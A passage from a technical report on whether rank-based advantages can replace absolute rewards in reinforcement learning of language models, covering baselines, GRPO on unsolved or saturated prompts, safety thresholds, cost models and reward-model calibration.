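Suppose a policy writes a response with reward −6 half the time and one with reward −9 the other half, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the −6 response. If the baseline is the policy's average reward, −7.5, the update is +0.75 whichever response it samples. A fixed threshold of 0 never gives a failure a positive advantage. With that threshold as the baseline, the update is −3 after the −6 response and +4.5 after the −9 response. These updates also average +0.75, although half of them make the better response less likely. CoRPO and mean-centring therefore push the policy in the same direction on average on prompts where the group mean is always below the threshold.

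The same argument applies to ranks. Let $F$ be the share of the policy's responses that score lower than a given response. If the other responses in the group come from the same policy, the response outranks a share $F$ of them on average, and its expected rank advantage is $4F-2$. The −2 is a baseline, so changing it doesn't change the expected update. On a prompt the policy always fails, we could subtract another 2 from every rank advantage, so that they run from −4 to 0 and no failure gets a positive number. The sign of the advantage is therefore a poor guide to whether training is going wrong.

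In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) chose a family of programming puzzles, set in an invented language, that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model never solved in 128 attempts. When the reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the model learned nothing from GRPO. They then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed, so a program that failed two tests ranked above one that failed five. The model improved at first but stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs passing every test.

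Sun and colleagues then used this partial-credit training as a warm-up and switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Reinforcing the least bad programs had evidently brought the policy close enough to produce an occasional complete solution, but raising the full-pass rate took an absolute standard that rewarded only programs passing every test. Ranking the programs by the share of tests passed would give the same order as the partial-credit reward, so training on those ranks would probably have stalled too.

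### When the least bad response leads nowhere

That stall is one way the defence fails. The defence depends on a higher score bringing the policy closer to a good response, but a program that passes nine tests out of ten may use an approach that can never pass the tenth. Garg and colleagues raise the same concern about language models that grade answers on a scale, since a judge may give a wrong answer partial credit for sounding careful. The expected update then raises the mean score, as it should, without producing more correct answers.

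Small groups weaken the defence by making each update less reliable. A response that is worse than 70% of what the policy writes for a prompt would always get a negative advantage if its rank were exact. In a group of four, it lands in the top half by luck about 22% of the time, compared with 13% in a group of eight and 5% in a group of 16. These errors cancel on average, but a training run draws only a limited number of groups, and early updates change which responses the policy samples later.

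Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) show in *Beyond variance reduction* how much that feedback can matter. They trained simple policies to choose among a few actions with fixed rewards, using different baselines that gave the same expected update. With a low baseline, nearly every sampled action gets a positive advantage, so the policy repeats whatever it tried. With a high baseline, the policy becomes less likely to repeat its last action and keeps exploring.

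In one test with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs settled permanently on the worse action, depending on the step size. In another, Chung and colleagues compared two baselines whose updates had the same mean and variance. The lower baseline sometimes led to the second-best action, while every run with the higher one found the best. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) suggests that restraining the updates in this way may matter more than reducing noise, the usual reason for choosing a baseline.

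In a group of failures, the group mean is a lower baseline than an acceptability threshold, so these results give some reason to prefer the threshold. But they come from natural policy gradient, which makes very large updates when it samples an unlikely action. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient is safer in the two-action case. Language-model experiments by Nie and colleagues provide some support for the threshold. With groups of four and a success rate of 25%, they calculate an expected update of 2.0 times $\nabla p$ for their fixed reference and 1.4 times for the group-mean baseline. A third method, which gave all-wrong groups a small negative advantage, had an expected update of only 1.0 times $\nabla p$. It still scored 45.9%, compared with 28.4% for the group-mean baseline, so the expected update alone did not predict which method would learn most in 200 steps.

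The defence is weakest when the policy never samples the good response. Suppose every answer to a prompt is unsafe, a refusal would get a reward of 0, and the policy refuses once in a million attempts. The chance of seeing even one refusal in 10,000 groups of eight is about 8%. Until one appears, ranking and mean-centring only move probability among the unsafe answers, because their advantages sum to zero. A fixed threshold lowers the probability of all the sampled answers, but most of that probability would go to other responses that were already fairly likely, and those may be unsafe too.

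Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several methods for training a model when every sample fails. The task was to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, which a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model never managed. Dr. GRPO failed, as expected. So did two methods that reward individual reasoning steps and one that encourages varied attempts. The step-based methods could assign little credit because a step earns credit only if some continuation from it succeeds. When a stronger model supplied the continuations, some steps did earn credit, but the policy still failed and often filled its responses with repeated characters.

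Relying on negative advantages can make training fail. The method that encourages variety gives failures a large negative weight when success is rare. On an easier graph that Dr. GRPO could solve, these weights drove the policy to repeat the same characters, and its success rate stayed at zero. A threshold far above anything the policy can reach could do similar damage, since every response would get a large negative advantage.

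Adding easier problems did work, but the choice of problem mattered. When half of the training graphs had five branches of five nodes, the model learned those and then the original task, with no change to the algorithm. Graphs with two branches didn't help with the harder task because the model learned to explore only two branches. Graphs with paths of two nodes didn't help either, because the model learned to look up the answer directly.

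### When every response is good

With right-or-wrong rewards, a solved prompt drops out of training because all its advantages become zero. The remaining updates come from prompts the policy still sometimes fails. Rank advantages computed from a reward model's scores don't fade this way, because the scores are almost never exactly equal. Choi and colleagues present this as a strength of GOPO. They say that ranking amplifies small but reliable differences, whereas other methods filter out prompts whose rewards vary little.

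Whether continued pressure helps depends on what the remaining differences measure. The best evidence comes from *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained only on 4,300 mathematics problems that a model had solved eight times out of eight. Some versions added a second score to the right-or-wrong reward. When every answer is right, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns even a small second score into a full-sized update, so the experiment is a fair substitute for a test of ranking. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

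| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Plus reward model's score | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Plus judge's score for reasoning | 30.01 | 38.23 |
| Plus judge's score for variety | 27.97 | 35.11 |
| Equal positive advantage for every right answer | 29.15 | 32.90 |
| Two deliberately wrong answers per group | 31.53 | 41.22 |

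Sorting right answers by a reward model's score helped both models a little, while sorting them by how unusual they were left both slightly worse than no training. Ranking would push the model equally hard in either case. The equal positive advantage came from adding two imaginary rewards of 0 to each group, which lowers the mean below the reward for a right answer. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a similar method for both all-right and all-wrong groups. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it helped the smaller model slightly but left the larger one below its untrained score. All five versions they tried on the larger model did worse than plain GRPO.

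The method in the last row replaces two of the eight responses with wrong solutions that the policy writes on request. This did best on both models, but only when the solutions were wrong throughout. Changing just the final answer of a correct solution created the same contrast in rewards but lowered the averages to 27.70 and 33.38, below plain GRPO. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because almost half of the larger model's gain over GRPO came from one benchmark, GPQA, where GRPO had fallen well below the untrained model, and the average on Llama-3.1-8B rose by only 0.66 points.

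Reinforcing good answers can also narrow a model's abilities. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO and found that training mostly raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely. The model solved more theorems than before training when it had up to 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had hundreds.

As a remedy, He and colleagues rank the proofs in each group by how likely the policy was to write them, and reduce the reward of the likelier correct ones by up to a quarter. With this reward and two passes over each batch, the model solved 8,065 of 9,600 training theorems, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO. They still skip groups in which every proof is correct, because only the ranking by likelihood would separate those proofs, and they did not want it to dominate a batch. Skipping these groups requires knowing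 that every proof is correct, which a ranking can't establish.

### Solved prompts, hopeless prompts and curricula

Developers use absolute rewards to manage training as well as to compute updates. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a first attempt at reinforcement learning in which the mean reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The base model could not do the task, so every sample in every group was wrong and training could not change the model. The flat mean reward revealed the problem, which the mean rank advantage could not have done because it is also zero in successful runs.

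With right-or-wrong rewards, stored ranks show when a group is uniform, because every response ties. But they don't show whether the policy always solves the prompt or always fails it. Filtering by the spread of rewards has the same limitation, because the spread is zero in both cases. Reference quantiles can't distinguish the two cases either if the reference model always gets the same result as the policy, because every response then gets a quantile of 1.

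This information affects several routine decisions. Yang and colleagues checked for newly solved prompts during training, found 443 by step 80, and paired them with deliberately wrong answers. Prakash and Buvanesh could build their curriculum only because they knew which graphs the model sometimes solved. Developers can also use success rates to decide how many responses to sample for each prompt, and two prompts' success rates can differ even when their ranks are identical. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt the policy solves half the time needs 11 responses for GRPO's average update to reach 95% of its large-group size, while a prompt it solves 5% of the time needs 69.

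A pipeline that computes ranks from scores can avoid this loss by logging the scores before discarding them. The loss is harder to avoid when a judge only compares pairs, because there are no scores to log. If the judge ranks correct responses above incorrect ones, checking the highest- and lowest-ranked responses in each group would be enough to tell whether the group is all bad, all good or mixed. Every response has failed if the highest-ranked one fails, and every response has passed if the lowest-ranked one passes.

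## Can ranked rewards enforce a safety threshold?

A developer might require that a model never send a response scoring below $t$, or that its expected harm stay at or below $d$. Ranks alone don't contain enough information to check either rule. Subtracting a constant can push every score in a group below $t$ without changing the order, so a procedure that receives only ranks must act the same before and after the subtraction. If it ever sends a response, it will send one below $t$ for some set of scores, so the only rank-based procedure that always meets the score threshold is one that never sends a response.

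Checking the limit on expected harm also requires knowing how large the costs are. Suppose nine out of ten responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 1, where a positive cost means harm. The average is −0.8. If the tenth response has a cost of 20 instead, the average is 1.1, which breaks a limit of 0. The ranking and the set of harmful responses are the same in both cases, so a developer who knew only those couldn't check the limit. A cap on the share of harmful responses is easier to check, because it requires knowing only whether each response is harmful.

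Ranks can express a rule that compares the policy with the reference model. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the policy's costs stochastically smaller than the reference model's, so that, for any cutoff, the policy exceeds it no more often than the reference model does. Applying an increasing function to every cost preserves this property, but the function must be the same for every prompt because the costs are pooled across prompts. The developer doesn't need to know where the true threshold lies, but if the reference model is harmful half the time, the rule allows the policy to be too.

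Chittepu and colleagues' training objective is less strict. It adds up the gaps between the two models' cost quantiles, so it depends on magnitudes, but it counts only the quantiles where the policy improves. A policy that lowered its cost by 1 on 99% of the quantiles and raised it by 50 on the worst 1% would still score 0.99. In their tests, the method produced less harmful responses than an earlier method that limits average cost, with competitive helpfulness.

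### When the best response isn't good enough

Best-of-N selection can fail even with a perfect reward model. If 5% of a policy's responses to a prompt are acceptable, a batch of 32 contains no acceptable response about 19% of the time. The system should then refuse, ask a person or sample again, but the order of the 32 responses doesn't show whether any of them is acceptable.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train a reward model that can tell. Labellers choose among several responses or reject them all, and the model gives the chance of choosing response $i$ as

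$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}} .$$

The 1 in the denominator is $e^0$, because rejection has a fixed score of 0. Adding a constant to every reward now changes the predictions, unlike in the Bradley-Terry model. A response's reward is the log-odds that a labeller would choose it over rejection, so a positive reward means "acceptable for this prompt".

Knowing that zero marks the threshold isn't enough to enforce it when the scores contain errors. Rho and Lee had a small language model continue film reviews and used a sentiment classifier in place of labellers, treating positive text as acceptable. False acceptances, where the reward model rated its top choice acceptable but the classifier did not, rose from 104 with one sample per prompt to 210 with 32, even though the average quality of the chosen responses improved. On a hard prompt, more samples mean more chances for a bad response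 to get a mistakenly high score.

They therefore raise the bar as $N$ grows. If $F(r)$ is the share of responses to hard prompts that score at most $r$, the threshold $\tau_N$ solves

$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0).$$

It was 0.260 for four samples and 0.748 for 32. Drawing up to two batches of 16 and stopping once a response cleared the bar cut false acceptances to 63, while the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The share of approvals that were correct rose from 88.0% to 94.3%. Together with the counts, those percentages imply that the system also approved about a third fewer good responses. (They also imply 1,750 approvals at the start, on what Rho and Lee describe as 1,000 test prompts, so at least one figure must be wrong.)

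### Adding up ranks

Developers often score helpfulness and safety separately and combine the results. Suppose four responses to a question about a dangerous chemical get the scores below, and a safety score under 0 is unacceptable. The last column shows the sum of each response's helpfulness and safety advantages, which are calculated separately using Choi and colleagues' formula.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum of scores | Sum of z-scores | Sum of rank advantages |
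|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | −9.0 | −7.7 | −0.38 | 0 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.91 | 0 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.65 | 0 |

Response A is 0.3 points more helpful than D and 10.5 points less safe, but their summed ranks are equal. The helpfulness and safety rankings are exact opposites, so every response's advantages cancel and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. With z-scores, D gets the lowest total even though it is the safest response, because standardising gives the 0.3-point range in helpfulness about as much weight as the 10.5-point range in safety.

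Ranking the responses by the sum of their raw scores would give a sensible order here, but the developer needs the magnitudes to compute those sums. Raw sums also let a high helpfulness score offset harm, so A would have come first if it had scored 12 for helpfulness.

### Cost models with a meaningful zero

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, treat safety as a limit on training. They train one model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm. For the cost model, labellers say which of two responses is more harmful, and they also mark each response as safe or unsafe. A safe response must pose no risk in any of 14 categories. The comparisons enter the loss in the usual Bradley-Terry form, and each label adds

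$$-\log\sigma\big(s\,C(x,y)\big), \qquad s = +1 \text{ if unsafe},\; -1 \text{ if safe}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss for a comparison with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is 0. Comparisons between real responses determine only the differences between their costs, and the labels set the overall level.

Dai and colleagues limit the average cost of responses because they found it too hard to guarantee the ideal, a cost of at most 0 for every response. During training, a multiplier sets how heavily cost counts against helpfulness. It rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. After three rounds of training, human labellers judged 2.45% of the responses harmful, down from 53.08% for the starting model. Each round also used newly collected data, so the drop can't be attributed to the limit alone. None of seven fixed weights on cost balanced helpfulness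 and harmlessness as well as the changing multiplier did, which is better evidence that the threshold itself helped.

The zero threshold is only as reliable as the cost model. In the first round, the cost model put 95.6% of test responses on the correct side of zero, but in the next two rounds the figure was only about 85%. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the cost model assigned a cost of 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical", apparently because of the alarming words.

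Pandit and colleagues also argue that comparisons can overwhelm the labels, since $K$ responses yield $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ labels. The objection is weaker than these counts suggest, because the loss that Dai and colleagues give counts both labels again for every pair. When a response has a cost of 0, its "safe" label contributes a gradient of size one half per pair that lowers the cost, while a comparison with a lower-cost response contributes a smaller one that raises it. Pandit and colleagues prefer to train on safety labels alone, but Dai and colleagues had found that a plain safety classifier gave a much weaker training signal than their cost model, so the evidence is mixed.

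An average limit also lets harmless responses offset a harmful one. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) documents this in simulated control tasks, where policies can meet their average cost limit while a few episodes far exceed it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the harm threshold at 0 and requires high confidence that the average limit holds. This protects against a misleading sample but still allows a few very harmful responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing its weights.

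### Keeping the threshold outside the advantages

The multiplier could combine relative advantages with an absolute limit. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) gives each response a violation score of 1 or 0 and raises the multiplier whenever the actual violation rate exceeds the target. The policy can then learn from z-scores, because the threshold acts through the multiplier.

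The order of operations matters. If a developer combines reward and violations into one score and then standardises it, the weight on constraint $k$ relative to its own z-scores becomes

$$\lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the multiplier, $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the violations in the group and $\sigma_S$ is that of the combined score. The price of a violation then depends on which other responses happen to be in the group. In a grid game with a permitted violation rate of 1%, this drove violations almost to zero even though the multipliers were small. In a driving benchmark it had the opposite effect, and compliance stayed too low with the multiplier near its maximum.

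Girgis and colleagues standardise the reward and each constraint separately before combining them, which preserves the ratio between the multipliers. The car stayed on the drivable area in 78.9% of ordinary driving scenes before reinforcement learning, 88.7% when they combined the reward and constraints before standardising, and 92.8% when they standardised first, which was still below the target threshold of 99%.

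*SAW* (2026) describes another reason to standardise rewards separately, which came from work on a method called GDPO. Standardising a summed reward can give different combinations of rewards the same advantage. In a group of two, a response gets a z-score of 1 whether it meets one more requirement than the other response or two more. Separate standardisation exaggerates small differences, as it did for response D, but a multiplier can correct for this by rising as long as violations are too common.

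This scheme should also work with ranks, because within a group, ranking scores of 0 and 1 with averaged ties keeps all the information that mean-centring keeps. With either ranking or mean-centring, the scheme fails when every response in a group violates the constraint, because the violation advantages are then all zero and a larger multiplier can't change them.

### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, build the threshold into the reward. They want the policy to write what the reference model would write if we kept only its good responses, so that each response's reference probability is multiplied by the chance that it is good. With $\beta=1$, the exact solution multiplies it by $e^u$, where $u$ is the reward. The reward must therefore be the logarithm of the chance that the response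 is good. If "good" means that people prefer it to a chosen reference response with score $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$, the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Each extra point of raw reward adds almost a full point to $u$ when a response scores far below the reference, but almost nothing when it scores far above. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Raw rewards increase the second response's probability relative to the first's by a factor of about 10, while the transformed rewards increase it by a factor of 1.01.

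Adding transformed rewards for helpfulness and safety gives the log of the chance that a response is good in both respects, if the two judgements are independent. In the table above, with reference scores of 1.0 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, that chance is 0.007% for A, 34% for B, 38% for C and 41% for D. Wang and colleagues give a harder case where raw sums also fail. One response beats the reference 90% of the time on each property, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw sums are equal, but under the transform the balanced response has 1.8 times the chance of being good in both respects.

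The reference score has to suit the prompt. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues use the scores of stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they estimate the 85th percentile of the reference model's scores. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected, because it only shifts the rewards by a constant. Using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 made results worse. The full transform gave better win rates than raw rewards at every distance from the reference model.

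With a single reward, ranking after the log-sigmoid transform would cancel the transform's effect, because the log-sigmoid is increasing and preserves order. With two rewards, ranking the sum of the transformed rewards would keep the improved order, but A would rank only one place below B.

### Putting violations at the bottom

A developer can build a safety threshold into a ranking by checking each response against the threshold, then placing every violating response below every compliant one. The ranking can then be used to apply the rule "never send a violating response", as long as the developer also records how many responses passed. This method requires an absolute judgement of each response before the ranking.

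Even when every compliant response ranks above every violating one, the usual rank formula doesn't enforce the threshold. If only two of eight responses comply, it also reinforces the best two violating ones, as in the previous section's example. If seven comply, the only violation gets −2 and the worst compliant response gets −1.43. That gap is the same as between two adjacent responses that differ only slightly in style.

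Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, separate the two classes more forcefully. They train a controller for a hybrid vehicle whose battery must end a trip of 3,605 steps within 0.002 of a target charge. Each run $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \hat A_i - K\,\bar\xi_i - K_c\,\bar e_i + s\,I_i ,$$

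where $\hat A_i$ is the ordinary standardised advantage, $\bar\xi_i$ is the size of the violation in multiples of the tolerance, $\bar e_i$ is the distance from the target (capped at 1), and $I_i$ is 1 for a compliant run and 0 otherwise. Although they call this ranking, it uses the size of each violation.

Their theorem says that compliant runs get a higher average advantage than violating runs whenever

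$$K > \frac{2\max|\hat A|}{\min \bar\xi},$$

with the minimum taken over the violating runs. It needs at least one run of each kind, so it is silent when every run violates. The method still favours smaller violations in that case, which is the defence of reinforcing the least bad response from the previous section.

The experiments don't really test the theorem. Its condition depends on the largest $|\hat A|$, which is normally at least 1 when advantages are standardised. Rownak and colleagues capped $K$ at 0.10, so the condition would require even the smallest violation to be more than 20 times the tolerance. They attribute the observed separation partly to the method's additional use of a conventional penalty on violations. On average, 75.4% of runs complied late in training, compared with 27.4% for PPO with a multiplier, but the target was 99%.

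Stronger separation made the results worse. Raising the cap on $K$ to 0.5, 1 and 2 lowered performance each time, and doubling the bonus $s$ from 0.5 to 1 made the policy collapse because compliance dominated the order. These checks used one random seed and a small controller, so the results may not carry over to language models, but they are evidence against assuming that a strict order is harmless.

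*GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains theorem provers using a threshold, whether the proof is valid, to set the sign of the advantage. On problems where few attempts succeed, valid proofs get a positive advantage and invalid ones a negative one, while other rewards, such as one for brevity, change only its size. If every proof in a group fails, *GDEPO* samples again until one succeeds or it reaches a set number of attempts. Unlike the rank formula, this sign rule never reinforces a violating response just because the rest of the group is worse.

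### Adding an anchor

Another option is to add a response of known acceptability, an anchor, to each group before ranking. Groups C and D from earlier in the report scored −9 to −6 and 6 to 9. If the anchor scores 0, it ranks first in group C, and the four original responses get 1, 0, −1 and −2. In group D it ranks last, and they get 2, 1, 0 and −1. The two groups, which had identical ranks without the anchor, now have different ones, and the anchor's place shows how many responses passed. This also works with a judge that only compares pairs, because ranking the anchor doesn't require scores.

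Adding copies of the anchor widens the gap in advantage between compliant and violating responses. With as many copies as responses, every compliant response gets a positive advantage and every violating response gets a negative one. In a group of eight, adding eight copies increases the gap between the worst compliant response and the best violating one from 0.57 to 2.4. With very many copies, all compliant responses get nearly 2 and all violating responses get nearly −2, so the reward is effectively pass-or-fail.

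Anchors alone don't solve the case where every sampled response violates the threshold. On a prompt that the policy always fails, they act mostly as a baseline, which doesn't change the expected update. To move the policy towards an acceptable response it never samples, the developer would also have to train on the anchor's text. A refusal used this way would become more likely on prompts where every answer was unsafe and less likely where every answer was acceptable. But because the policy didn't write the refusal, the basic update would need a correction to follow the gradient of expected reward.

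The choice of anchor matters as much as the choice of threshold. A stock refusal is safer than an acceptable answer needs to be, so requiring every answer to be at least as safe would reject some acceptable answers. The reward model can also wrongly score a refusal as harmful, as in the social engineering example, in which case harmful answers could rank above it.

With a single anchor, the developer can count violating responses and so cap their share. To limit expected harm, the developer would need several anchors with known levels of harm, such as 1, 10 and 100. A response ranked between the second and third anchors would then have a harm between 10 and 100. A response ranked worse than the last anchor could do any amount of harm above 100, so the limit would hold only if the developer also knew the most harm a response could do.

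## Is the magnitude in a reward model's score worth keeping?

Ranking may lose little of value when it discards the magnitudes of a reward model's scores. Most reward models learn from comparisons, which don't determine the overall level of the scores and only roughly determine the gaps between them.

### What comparisons determine

Bradley-Terry training never corrects the level of the scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its best reward model scored responses in a standard benchmark between −33.5 and 2.7. Its labellers could also reject both responses as invalid, which is direct information about level, but those rejections were removed before training. For uses such as a safety cut-off, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step that turns scores into probabilities.

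Comparing responses to different prompts could supply the missing level. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. If labellers compare code only with code and recipes only with recipes, a code score can't be compared with a recipe score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. It also shows that, if scores are normally distributed, they tend to be further apart for responses to different prompts than for responses to the same prompt, which makes the responses easier to order. The drawback is that labellers would have to decide whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre bug fix.

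Gaps between scores are more meaningful, because the Bradley-Terry model measures all of them in log-odds. But their relative sizes depend on the model's assumptions about noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry from a more general model by assuming that the noisy difference in quality between two responses follows a logistic distribution. Suppose people prefer the better response 73% of the time in one pair and 99.9% of the time in another. The second gap is about seven times the first with logistic noise, but about five times with normal noise. The order of the responses is the same in both cases.

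Sometimes no set of scores fits labellers' choices exactly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that log-odds match some set of scores only if they sum to zero around every cycle of responses. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, so the log-odds for A over C should be 2. If labellers skim that last pair and its log-odds come out at 1, no three scores can reproduce all three log-odds. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, Bradley-Terry training would produce gaps of about 0.7 between A and B, 0.7 between B and C, and 1.4 between A and C.

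Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, and a single choice can't show how often people would make it. I think this objection is weaker than it sounds.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that training a reward model is logistic regression on score differences. Logistic regression routinely estimates probabilities from cases that each occurred only once, by pooling similar cases. The accuracy of these estimates is limited by how well the network identifies similar pairs.

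Overconfidence is a more serious problem. If a reward model orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores still lowers the loss, so the size of the gaps between scores depends partly on when training stopped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for the losses it uses on graded preferences and adds a penalty to stop the growth.

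### Reliability is not importance

Even a correct score gap measures how reliably people prefer one response, not how much the preference matters. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would choose the improved response whether it fixed a spelling error or dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements similar gaps.

They also found that the distribution of the monetary values labellers stated had a sharper peak and thinner tails than the logistic distribution, and they treat this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. That evidence is weak because the model restricts how often people choose each response within a pair, not how the gaps in value between responses vary from pair to pair.

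Ranking doesn't recover importance either, and it doesn't remove bias. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* notes that a habitual preference for concise answers can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Whenever that preference outweighs the difference in quality between two answers, it reverses their order, and ranking keeps them reversed.

### The order-preservation theorem

The best theoretical argument for ranking is in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It calls a reward $r$ rank-preserving if $r(y) > r(z)$ whenever $r_{\text{true}}(y) > r_{\text{true}}(z)$. If the reference model gives every response nonzero probability and at least two responses differ in true reward, then the policy that maximises any rank-preserving reward with a KL penalty has a higher mean true reward than the reference model.

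The exact solution shows why. It multiplies each response's reference probability by $w = e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so the change in mean true reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_{\text{true}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_{\text{true}}] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(w,\, r_{\text{true}})}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]} .$$

The covariance between $w$ and $r_{\text{true}}$ is half the average of $(w(y)-w(z))(r_{\text{true}}(y)-r_{\text{true}}(z))$ over independent responses $y$ and $z$ from the reference model. If $r$ ranks responses correctly, the two differences never have opposite signs, so the covariance is positive no matter how inaccurate the gaps between $r$'s scores are.

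A second theorem shows that a broad class of loss functions recovers the true order from unlimited data if people choose the truly better response more than half the time and every pair can occur in the data, even if the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold. Some of these losses, called symmetric losses, don't recover the exact magnitudes but tolerate wrong labels better.

Nishimori and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the UltraFeedback dataset. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model trained with a symmetric loss won 60.7% of comparisons with the dataset's reference responses, and the one trained with DPO won 55.5%. With no labels flipped, the figures were 63.3% and 60.3%. This supports giving up exact magnitudes when labels are unreliable, although their theory assumes errors are equally likely on every pair, and they acknowledge that labellers make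 more mistakes when responses are similar.

The theorem guarantees that the policy improves but doesn't guarantee that it is the best possible one. For a small KL budget, a policy trained on a substitute reward achieves a fraction of the best possible gain. That fraction equals the correlation between the substitute and the true reward, measured over the reference model's responses. If true rewards are normally distributed, their correlation with reference quantiles is $\sqrt{3/\pi}$, or about 0.98, so ranking loses only about 2% of the best possible gain.

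Quantile rewards do much worse when disasters are rare. Suppose 99% of responses are almost equally good and 1% are disastrous. A policy can eliminate the disasters with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, but one trained on quantiles would remove only 22% of them at that divergence. At $\beta=0.1$ it would remove nearly all of them, but its divergence would be 1.3 nats.

The theorem also assumes that the policy can set every response's probability freely, and its notation omits prompts. When prompts share parameters, rewards that order responses correctly on every prompt can still favour a policy change that brings small gains on two prompts and a large loss on a third, as in the earlier medical example. The theorem doesn't cover group rank advantages either, because it requires a fixed reward and these advantages change as the policy changes.

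### Graded preferences

Labels that record the strength of a preference can help a reward model only if magnitudes are more than noise. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators per pair rated both responses for helpfulness and then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better. Preference strength had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in ratings, probably partly because annotators stayed consistent with the ratings they had just given. Different annotators agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Removing outlying answers and pairs with no clear preference raised kappa to 0.88, but this filtering removes much of the disagreement by design.

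Wang and colleagues then trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on the pairs and evaluated them on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models choose the better response. Multiplying each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%. Using the strength as a minimum gap between the scores left accuracy at 91.5%.

The multiplier also changes what a reward gap means. If three people slightly prefer A and one finds B much better, and each vote enters training separately, the gap between A and B is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, without the multiplier and 0 with it. Since RewardBench tests only order, the result shows that graded labels help a model learn the order, perhaps because strong preferences are more reliable. With the same weighting, DPO produced a policy that scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, against 52.8 without it.

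Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to simulate annotators. When that model gave one response an 80% chance of being better, a two-level label was 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, while a five-level label was always 0.8. They trained two small reward models on each kind of label and measured their accuracy on RewardBench.

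| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

A graded label partly substitutes for repeated votes on the same pair. But this is a best case, because the simulated grades are designed to be correct on average.

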